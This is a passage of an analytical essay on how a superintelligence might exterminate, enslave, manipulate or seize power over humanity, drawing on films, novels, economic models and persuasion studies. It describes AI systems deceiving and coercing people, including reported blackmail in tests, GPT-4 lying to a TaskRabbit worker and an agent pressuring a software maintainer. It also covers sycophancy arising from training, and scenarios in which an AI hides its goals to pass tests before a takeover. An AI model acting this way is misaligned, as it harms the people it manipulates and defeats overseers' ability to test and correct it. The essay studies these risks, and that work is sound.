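If the work takes 20 years, the probability is about 36 per cent when q is 5 per cent and about 82 per cent when q is 1 per cent. In both cases, waiting would be the better choice for the machine if an early attack was almost certain to cut off its own power. A patient machine that depended on people would therefore delay its attack, but it would still have a reason to attack. How much the delay helped people would depend on how well they used it to look for signs of trouble.

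A machine that was acting out a villain's part, or whose only goal was to finish a task this afternoon, might not be deterred from attacking even if its electricity was bound to fail next week. It could do terrible damage, but it would probably stop working before it had killed everyone.

People may also do much of the automating themselves, because it saves money. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

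Even with many robots, the machine could still depend on people. To do without them, it would also have to mine materials and make new robots, the chips inside them and the tools that make the chips. Nobody has ever run that whole chain without human workers, so any estimate of how long it would take to automate is a guess. The machine could stockpile parts to use while it automated the chain. It could also keep a few thousand people alive to do repairs, but that would be enslavement rather than extermination.

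### Would it spare people because it costs so little?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so much bigger. This idea is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the piece.

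He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. It would have to leave a gap for Earth, and he agrees that the gap would be tiny. Sunlight at distance d from the Sun spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. Its share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of 170 billion dollars, for 77.18 dollars. Arnault would never miss the money, but he doesn't send it to people just because they would like to have it.

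The comparison shows that even at a very low price, something may not be worth buying for someone who has no use for it, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Arnault has to turn strangers down partly because there are so many of them. If everyone alive asked him for 77.18 dollars, the total would be more than 600 billion dollars, over three times his fortune. By contrast, a superintelligence near the Sun would have only one inhabited planet to consider.

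Rich people also give money to causes they care about, so much depends on whether the machine would care about people even slightly. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of the essay on the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky's conclusion is explicitly about superintelligences that "don't care about you". A machine that valued human survival as much as a billionth of the Sun's output would be willing to leave the gap, since that would mean giving up less than half that much sunlight. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's comparison with nation-states suggests that AIs might well care this much. But a machine that cared only a little might not do much for people. If it found life on Earth interesting, it could keep it as a kind of museum, with room for far fewer than eight billion people.

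People might also offer to trade for their sunlight, but that would work only if they had something a superintelligence wanted, such as their labour.

Sparing humanity could also require a superintelligence to give up a much larger share of its resources than one part in 2.2 billion. It would start out on Earth, and until it had built an industry in space, the land and energy that people use would be a large part of everything within its reach. Even later, it might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the Sun as a source of material for computers, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. A machine that took the Sun apart would have to leave some of it shining or light Earth artificially to keep people alive.

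Sparing people would also carry the risk that they would interfere. If the machine was worried about a rival, it would have to consider the chance that the people it spared would build one. It could reduce that chance by watching them and restricting their computers, which might still take few resources. Humanity would then survive, but under permanent surveillance and restrictions.

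## What use would a superintelligence have for enslaved humans?

A superintelligence that let people live but watched them forever and restricted what they could build would be holding them captive in a mild sense. Stories about enslavement usually describe harsher treatment, and the machines in them have very different reasons for it.

### Four kinds of enslavement

Forced labour is the most literal kind of enslavement. In *The Terminator*, the soldier from the future shows a number burned into his arm and says the machines kept some prisoners alive to load corpses into disposal units.

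In *The Matrix* (1999), machines that have won a war against humanity use people's bodies for energy rather than work. They grow people in pods and occupy their minds with a simulation of life in the late twentieth century.

A machine could also confine people for their own good, as the robots do in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*. The physicist Max Tegmark describes milder versions of this among the twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). His "benevolent dictator" bans weapons, rival superintelligences and attempts to escape surveillance, but otherwise lets each region make its own laws. His "protector god" steps in only to prevent disasters and may hide its existence. People would still largely run their own affairs under a protector god, so calling them slaves would be an exaggeration.

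Finally, a machine could hold people captive out of cruelty, as the computer does in Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, or out of curiosity. In Tegmark's "zookeeper" outcome, an AI replaces humanity but keeps a few people alive like zoo animals. He also lists the reverse, an "enslaved god" that people confine and put to work.

### Could people serve as batteries?

In *The Matrix*, the rebel leader Morpheus explains that people blackened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power, and that the machines turned to human body heat instead. This would be a very poor source of energy. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off nearly all of that energy as heat. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the average output is

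2,000 × 4,184 / 86,400 ≈ 97 watts

or about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. The machines could use only a little of it. An engine that runs on heat needs a warm side and a cool side, and even a perfect one can turn no more than this share of the heat into work:

1 − T(cool) / T(warm)

The temperatures are in kelvin. For a body at 37 °C (310 K) in a room at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is a little over 5 per cent, so each prisoner would supply at most about 5 watts. Even in a room at freezing point, the limit is only 12 per cent. If the machines instead burned each prisoner's food in a power station that turned 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, they would get 39 watts and wouldn't need the pods or the simulation.

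The prisoners would also need food. The machines in the film liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, but a body contains only about 150,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one person for two or three months. The rest would have to come from another source, which the machines could use directly for power. Morpheus mentions that they have a form of fusion.

Human brains might be more useful to a superintelligence than body heat. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a paper on the economics of advanced AI, cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But nobody knows how to load a new program into a brain, and a superintelligence would also need a calculation that brains do better than chips.

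### Would human work pay for human food?

Slaveholders profited when a slave's work was worth more than the cost of feeding and guarding him. Human work might not be worth that much to a machine that could do everything better. Some people find reassurance in comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can assemble 100 circuit boards or wash 20 windows, while a person can assemble one board or wash two windows. Washing two windows takes the robot six minutes, enough time to assemble ten boards. The person gives up only one board to wash them. If the robot's owner pays the person four boards for the job, the owner ends up six boards ahead and the person three.

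However, nobody would give more than ten boards for an hour of the person's work, because a robot could do the same work in six minutes. If a robot rents for 10 dollars an hour, the person's hour is worth at most one dollar. Ten hours of work would bring in up to 10 dollars, which is enough if food and shelter cost five dollars a day. If robots become so plentiful that the rent falls to one dollar an hour, the same ten hours bring in at most one dollar. If food and shelter still cost five dollars, the person can't survive on the wage, even though trading still leaves both sides better off than not trading.

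Matthew Barnett makes the general argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett starts from a standard model in which output depends on technology A, labour L and capital K, such as factories and railways:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, the wage falls if AIs add to the supply of labour faster than technology and capital can offset. More factories would help, but they also need land and energy, which are limited, so a and b add up to less than 1. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital cuts the wage by about 60 per cent. Technology would have to become two and a half times as productive to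 keep the wage unchanged.

Barnett thinks that rapid innovation could keep wages high for many years, but not for ever, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, if wages fell too low to buy food, workers died and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AIs could replace the workers who died, so wages might not recover. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, state benefits or charity.

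Restrepo is more hopeful about wages. In his model, as in the window example, a worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. As computing expands, workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero. But their total wages never fall below what they were before AGI, because workers could always withdraw and produce things in the old way. He admits this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, since those who withdrew would have to compete with the AIs for it. The argument also assumes that people are free to withdraw, so it doesn't apply to slaves.

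If wages fell below subsistence, a superintelligence would have little reason to enslave workers, because feeding them would cost more than they produced. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that there are far fewer horses now than before the car was invented, and that we keep them largely for entertainment. Working horses were forced labourers in a sense, and most of their work ended when engines could do it more cheaply.

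### Would a machine force people to work or pay them?

There could be a period in which a superintelligence still needed human maintainers. Their work would then be worth far more than their food. Let s be the daily cost of keeping a worker alive, g the cost of guarding him, including any sabotage, and w the wage he would accept. Forcing him to work is cheaper than paying him if

s + g < w

If a worker's food and shelter cost 20 dollars a day, guarding costs 50 and the wage is 200, enslaving the worker saves 130 dollars a day. A superintelligence would save the most by enslaving skilled workers, who could demand high wages. But they could also do the most damage, since a resentful technician might ruin weeks of production at a chip factory. A superintelligence could reduce that risk by watching the technician's every movement, which slaveholders could never do.

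Early on, a superintelligence would attract much less attention by paying workers than by forcing them. If it rounded people up before it controlled the police and the army, the police and the army would probably try to stop it. Employees would come willingly and might not know who was paying them. Forced labour therefore makes most sense after a machine has seized power but before robots can do all the work. Even then, it might need force only for jobs that people refused to do at any wage. People who controlled a superintelligence might keep servants for longer, because they could enjoy having them.

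### AI agents that already hire people

AI agents have already begun to pay people for physical work. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 with the slogan "Robots need your body", lets AI agents hire people for jobs such as taking photographs or attending meetings. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said it was probably a joke, but the site soon claimed 539,000 registered workers. On 20 February, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted only 303 active listings. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter earning nothing on the site.

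Most of the employers seem to be people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. The listings labelled the employer as human in 676 cases and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 account names. Nearly half of all the listings were for physical tasks. The labels may be wrong, and a listing doesn't mean that anyone did the work, since 404 had already been cancelled. Still, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent able to hire people gains all the physical abilities of a human, such as driving a car or moving objects.

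An AI agent called Luna has managed people for months at Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, the startup Andon Labs gave Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. Some applicants reportedly didn't realise they were talking to an AI. The trade news site blooloop quotes Andon Labs as saying that general-purpose robots aren't good enough yet, "so Luna needed to hire humans".

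Luna watches the staff through security cameras. It tightened the rules on phone use after seeing a worker on the phone during a quiet hour, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. It also recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only with a lot of human help. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy and first suggested a warning, then recommended dismissal after someone at Andon Labs asked a leading question. Human staff reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*.

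The workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) adds that a café the company runs in Sweden passed a labour inspection. Felix Carson, who works at the shop, described having an AI boss as "nauseating, but I'm here because I need work". Unlike a slave, he can resign, but his remark suggests that a machine with money could get many people to work for it without threatening anyone.

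### Torture and zoos

A machine that wanted captives for amusement or study would need so few that the resources required to keep them would hardly deter it. The computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" keeps five people alive for 109 years. It has already won its war and gains only revenge from them, so this form of enslavement depends more than any other on a human-like motive. A language model might act out the same hatred, but it would have to keep up the role for a very long time.

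A superintelligence could be curious about humans without having human-like motives, because knowledge is useful for many goals. If it expected to meet aliens, for example, it might study humans to learn how evolved creatures behave. But it might learn enough from records or simulations, and even if it needed captives, it would no longer need them once it had learned enough. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested in 2015 that people would become the robots' pampered pets, and that this would be good for people. But people keep pets largely because they enjoy their company, and we have no particular reason to expect a machine to enjoy human company.

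### Kept safe for ever

A machine without any human-like motive could still confine people for their own good if its instruction was to keep them safe and left out the other things they care about. The robots in *With Folded Hands* have such an instruction, called the Prime Directive. They even drug people who are unhappy about giving up everything risky, because they count unhappiness as a harm. Their inventor can't correct them because he made the directive impossible to change so that nobody could misuse the robots.

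A simple model shows how such a mistake could lead to total confinement. Let f be the amount of freedom the machine allows, from 0 to 1. Freedom brings a risk of injury, r, and the machine's goal gives freedom a value, v. The machine chooses f to make this as large as possible:

(v − r) × f

If v is greater than r, the machine allows complete freedom. If its designers forgot to include freedom, v is zero, and even a risk as small as one sprained ankle in every million walks makes confinement the best choice. This all-or-nothing choice is an exaggeration for a machine that gives some weight to freedom, which would probably allow safe activities and forbid dangerous ones.

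A machine whose goal was to prevent injuries would also have reason to confine everyone, even a shepherd in Patagonia whom Skynet could ignore, because he might fall off a cliff. It would still have that reason once robots could do people's work, whereas a machine that needed labour might lose interest in them. It would also resist anyone who tried to change its goal, since releasing people would lead to more injuries.

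Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a capable AI knows that nobody wants to be safe in this way. That is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would misunderstand its orders as Williamson's robots seem to. But training could still give it the wrong goal. An agent that learned to open chests came to value the keys, and a care robot rewarded for every day without an accident might come to value the absence of accidents. Developers would probably notice if it started locking elderly residents in their rooms, unless it waited until nobody could stop it.

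People might also ask for some of this protection. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a "Nanny AI" that would slow technological progress to keep humanity from destroying itself. Tegmark's benevolent dictator abolishes disease, poverty and crime, although some of its subjects resent the surveillance and having no say in humanity's future. If machines became much safer drivers than people, voters might well ban human driving. They could reverse that ban later, but Williamson's humans have no such choice. His robots have enough power to confine everyone, and they use drugs to make people content to stay.

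## Could a superintelligence get its way by manipulating people?

A superintelligence with no robots or weapons could still send messages, and if it persuaded the right people, they could do physical work for it and give it access to buildings and computer systems. Many accounts of an AI catastrophe begin this way, but manipulation also worries people who expect nothing so dramatic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides expert opinion into three camps. One camp expects AI to take over much human work without wiping people out or letting one country dominate the rest, but still considers mass manipulation a danger.

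### What counts as manipulation?

Manipulating people means influencing what they believe or do by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), gives roughly this definition. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and the study treats it as a special kind of manipulation. In honest persuasion, the persuader is open about the aim, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and lets the other person think them over. Coercion takes away options, for example by threatening to punish a refusal.

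Suppose a machine is trying to get a night guard to connect it to the internet. It persuades him honestly if it explains what the connection is for and why he should agree. It deceives him if it claims that his manager ordered the work, and coerces him if it threatens to tell his wife about his debts. It could also manipulate him without lying or making threats, by keeping him company through a month of lonely shifts and then making him feel guilty for refusing a friend. By these definitions, the blackmail in Anthropic's tests was coercion, and GPT-4 deceived the TaskRabbit worker when it claimed to have a vision impairment.

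Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories under three ideas: that manipulation bypasses reason, that it is a form of trickery, or that it is a form of pressure. Each idea fails to fit some ordinary cases. For example, a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone isn't tricking them, as the second idea requires, yet most people would call nagging manipulative.

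The entry also describes a surgeon who can truthfully tell a patient either that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die. Patients may be more likely to agree if they hear the first figure, and philosophers dispute whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating them. If the surgeon is, then an AI could also manipulate people using only true statements, and checking its facts would not reveal the manipulation.

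### Ava and Wintermute

In *Ex Machina*, the robot Ava lives locked up in the remote house of Nathan, who runs a search-engine company. Nathan invites Caleb, a young programmer, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava causes power cuts that disable the cameras, and during one she warns Caleb that Nathan is lying to him. When Caleb learns that Nathan plans to erase her memory and build a new model, he reprograms the doors to let her out. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. He had used Caleb's search history to pick him, and Caleb suspects that Nathan based Ava's face on the pornography Caleb had watched.

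Ava wants to escape. She tells Caleb she would like to stand at a busy crossing and watch people, and at the end of the film she does. She wouldn't need this seemingly human longing to have a reason to escape. Almost any goal she couldn't pursue from a locked room, or after losing her memory, would give her a reason to use Caleb. She would also have a practical reason to leave him behind, since he knows what she is.

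Wintermute, in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), is an AI owned by a rich family. It wants to merge with the family's other AI, which the law forbids. A human has to speak a password that Wintermute cannot know, so it recruits a team. It builds a new personality, Armitage, in the mind of a shattered soldier and uses him to hire Case, a hacker whose former employers damaged his nervous system. Armitage pays for the repair, but has surgeons plant sacs of poison in Case's blood vessels that will undo it unless he finishes the job. When Wintermute wants to talk to Case, it appears as people he knows.

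Wintermute gets most of its help by paying or coercing people, and it manipulates them when that isn't enough. Case eventually concludes that one of the family's founders gave Wintermute its urge to merge, so its motive comes from its design rather than from pride or hatred. Gibson also shows that a manipulated person can be unreliable. Armitage's old personality resurfaces before the job is done, and Wintermute has to kill him.

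### Recruiting people with words alone

Vinge's captive, locked in a house with only a data link, could plan for as long as it liked but needed some way to affect the outside world. The obvious way was to persuade the person at the other end of the link. In 2002, Yudkowsky tried this as a game. He played a confined AI in a text chat with people who were sure they would never let it out, and the first two let him out. He has never published the conversations, and the players knew no real machine would go free, so the game shows only that people who are sure they would refuse can be wrong.

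The claim that a machine could do the same with real people assumes several things. The machine must be able to predict what would influence its targets. It needs time with them, and they must trust it or at least whoever it pretends to be. They must also be able to do what it needs. A devoted follower without access to a laboratory would be no help in making a virus, and the people who have access may work in pairs or be trained to spot fraud.

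A simple calculation shows why the model of the targets matters so much. Suppose the machine approaches people one at a time. Each agrees with probability p, raises the alarm with probability q, and otherwise ignores the message. The probability that it finds k recruits before anyone raises the alarm is

(p / (p + q))ᵏ

Suppose one alarm is enough to stop the machine. If 1 person in 100 agrees to help it and 5 in 100 raise the alarm, it has a 17 per cent chance of finding one recruit before it is stopped and less than a 0.5 per cent chance of finding three. If it can pick out people who have an even chance of agreeing, and the risk of an alarm stays the same, its chance of finding three rises to 75 per cent. A machine that contacted thousands of people at once might find its recruits before anyone acted on the first complaint.

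In July 2026, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve harmful code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though the institute can't say whether it understood that the maintainer was a real person.

### How persuasive is AI now?

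In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Their final ratings differed by an average of 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. That average could come from many people moving a little, so it doesn't mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides.

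Conversations with two of the models shifted opinion 41 and 52 per cent more than a short written message from the same model. Giving information was the most effective tactic. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, while models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

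The models' claims were accurate 81 per cent of the time, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less truthful. One version of GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information. They estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be false. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

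These results leave open whether a skilled human would do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the most advanced models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion on the 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and how many points further the AI shifted it.

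| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished about four points behind it. But when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

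This suggests that AI persuades people less through some hypnotic power than by drawing on wide knowledge to produce a rapid stream of arguments. Whether that counts as manipulation is harder to say. Participants could not reliably tell when they were being misled, since their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no connection with the share of its claims that were false. Claims that arrive too fast to check could bypass people's reasoning even if no single claim was meant to mislead.

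Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, money or health, and in some conversations they also told it to use manipulative tactics. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful, so counting these tactics is a poor way to predict a model's influence.

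### From opinions to actions

A superintelligence would need people to do things for it, and changing their opinions may not change what they do. In their contest between AI and the experts, Hackenburg and colleagues let some participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

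Petitions are a closer test of political action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Focusing on information about the issue, which works well for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

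This suggests that a machine that needed helpers would do better to look for people who already sympathised with its stated cause than to convert opponents. It might present itself to an animal-rights activist as an ally against factory farming. However, signing a petition is free and legal. In another task, in which participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, the AI got only 2.3 more clicks from them. Nobody has shown that a ten-minute chat can get a technician to sabotage a laboratory, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment to test this.

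The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In a September 2026 follow-up to the study that tested the experts, typically ten months after participants' conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

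A machine could renew the effect by talking to people again. If each conversation moves someone by d points, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total just after each conversation approaches

d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r)

If d is 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect survives each month, the effect of monthly conversations would level off at about 17 points. If the fading is spread evenly over the month, roughly 80 per cent survives each week, and the effect of weekly conversations would level off at 50 points. That is almost certainly too high, because an argument should have less effect the tenth time someone hears it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as something that still needs testing. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a machine might not need to find a reason to contact them.

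How much the fading matters depends on the machine's goal. It would have to keep renewing its influence to keep a whole population obedient for years, but it would have to convince the night guard only for as long as it takes to plug in a cable.

The participants in these studies were paid to talk to a single persuader, and nobody interrupted to disagree. Outside an experiment, a voter also hears from relatives, newspapers and rival campaigns, which may have persuasive AI of their own, and many people would rather not discuss politics with a machine. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not protect people much, since studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Asking someone else may be a better defence. If the guard rang his manager before touching the cable, the machine would have to convince them both.

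### Would a superintelligence be far more persuasive?

The 2025 study offers a rough way to estimate how persuasion improves as models grow. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. If that trend continued, adding another 10 points would require

10^(10/1.59) ≈ 2,000,000

times as much computing power. Among the most advanced models, the researchers found no reliable link with size at all. How developers refined a model after its initial training mattered more, and two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

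Another reason to expect persuasion to level off is that people can read only so fast. If the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information, it must stop growing at that limit. The tie with the coached debaters is also evidence against the idea that these models use rhetorical techniques unknown to people.

But this trend describes language models in short text chats with strangers, so it may not apply to a superintelligence, which might use methods that nobody has tested. It could spend a year as someone's closest friend, or imitate the voice of a person they trust. It could also choose its targets, whereas the experiments report averages over everyone who took part. A method that worked on only one person in 1,000 would barely change the average, but it could be enough if that person had the right password and nobody else reported the attempt.

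A manipulator can also get someone to act without changing that person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but once the officer asks her to admit the man, the hospital's rules require her to. A machine that couldn't fool a safety inspector might fool someone whose report the inspector had to act on. This kind of skill depends on knowing how institutions work, and experiments on opinion don't measure it.

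### Manipulation that nobody plans

The manipulators described so far all wanted something from people, but a system can also come to manipulate its users because of how its developers train it. Suppose that a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and that users approve of flattering replies 55 per cent of the time and candid ones 50 per cent. At first, only 1 reply in 100 is flattering. If each round of training multiplies the ratio of flattering to candid replies by 55/50, more than half of the replies will be flattering after 50 rounds, and over 99 per cent after 100. This can happen even if nobody at the company asked for flattery and the chatbot has no goal concerning its users, because the training favours the replies that users reward.

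Real training is more complicated than this, but something similar happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to praise almost anything its users wrote. OpenAI later said that the update had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies in a new way, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

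In a controlled test in the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and had a chatbot send that one. With two openly available models, one small and one large, this increased the effect on opinion by 2.3 points. It also reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the program was trained only to predict persuasion. The procedure made the small model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a group with a modest budget could cause the same unintended loss of accuracy.

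Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation. The encyclopedia's example is an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever hold people's attention longest. It might settle on methods that we would certainly call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers think manipulation requires intention, which would mean the algorithm manipulates people only in a loose sense. Michael Klenk argues that it is enough to influence people without caring whether the method gives them good reasons. On his view the algorithm does manipulate people, because it keeps whatever works.

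Whether we call a chatbot's flattery manipulation affects whom we blame more than how much harm the system does. Someone who asks a flattering chatbot whether to quit her job for a hopeless business may lose her savings either way. This kind of manipulation has already happened. It requires no superintelligence, secret goal or human-like motive, so it assumes less than any other version of the scenario.

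Flattery is also badly suited to taking over the world. A flattering system tells a socialist that socialism is wise and a libertarian that libertarianism is, so it doesn't push people in a common direction. The danger is greater when the user holds power. A minister whose AI adviser praises every plan she proposes will make worse decisions, and she may come to trust it more than the officials who argue with her. If the adviser later began steering her toward a goal of its own, or of whoever controlled it, she would already trust it.

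## How could a superintelligence seize power, alone or on behalf of a few people?

Even if a minister trusts her AI adviser completely, she still has to sign the orders. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government removes this human step by giving a computer called Colossus direct control of the country's nuclear weapons so that it can prevent war. The builders put Colossus inside a mountain with its own reactor to protect it from enemies, but this also stops the builders from shutting it down.

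Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two governments agree, then become alarmed and cut the connection, and each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, but too late to save a Siberian town, and the two machines merge. Colossus has some programmers executed for trying to overload it. When technicians secretly start disarming the missiles, it detonates two of them, killing thousands, and tells the world to choose between plenty under its rule and death.

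Colossus sticks to its task of preventing war throughout. It can do this more reliably by ruling the world than by waiting for presidents to agree, and its builders didn't include human self-government in its goal. But the film makes a takeover look easy, because people hand over the weapons on the first day and the only machine that could have opposed Colossus joins it. A superintelligence in a company's data centre would have to reach that position on its own or with help from people who wanted a share of the power.

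### Winning a lead and keeping it

By the end of the film, Colossus has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition. It sets up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be a machine, a dictator or even a democratic world government.

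A big lead doesn't always produce a singleton. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it didn't use them to take over the world. It probably couldn't have, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. Amadori and colleagues describe how the first country with a superintelligence might stop others from catching up, by threatening or attacking all other AI programmes until they shut down.

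### How a takeover might unfold

The argument that a machine could get this far begins with a rapid gain in capability, like the explosion that Good expected once machines could design better machines. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, puts numbers on this. When AI becomes better at coding than the best human programmers, the leading company's research goes 4 times as fast as it would with people alone. When AI is far better than the best human researchers, it goes 250 times as fast, so in one month the company does as much as people alone would do in

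250 / 12 ≈ 21 years

A rival one month behind would therefore lack four months of ordinary research at the earlier point and 21 years of it at the later one. But the rival would get there a month later. The lead is decisive only if

T < L

where L is the length of the lead and T is the time the leader needs to turn its better AI into control over everyone else. This stage assumes that research doesn't slow down for lack of chips, and that no competitor is close behind or able to steal the work. Defenders hardly matter yet, unless they are willing to halt the research.

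The machine must then hide its goals. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, retells a story from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which researchers test a new AI in isolation and find nothing wrong. Earlier systems had become safer as they became more capable, so the researchers connect it to the internet. The AI had passed the tests because it understood that it had to look safe to be released. It continues to look safe while it secretly prepares a weapon, which eventually kills everyone.

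Fast progress makes concealment easier because the machine has less time to slip up and its testers have less time to catch it. Concealment is harder when there are rival systems, since developers could use one to check another. The most important assumption at this stage is that people can't read the machine's reasoning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that today's leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. This is evidence of one ability the machine would need, but it doesn't show that any system has kept a plan hidden for months.

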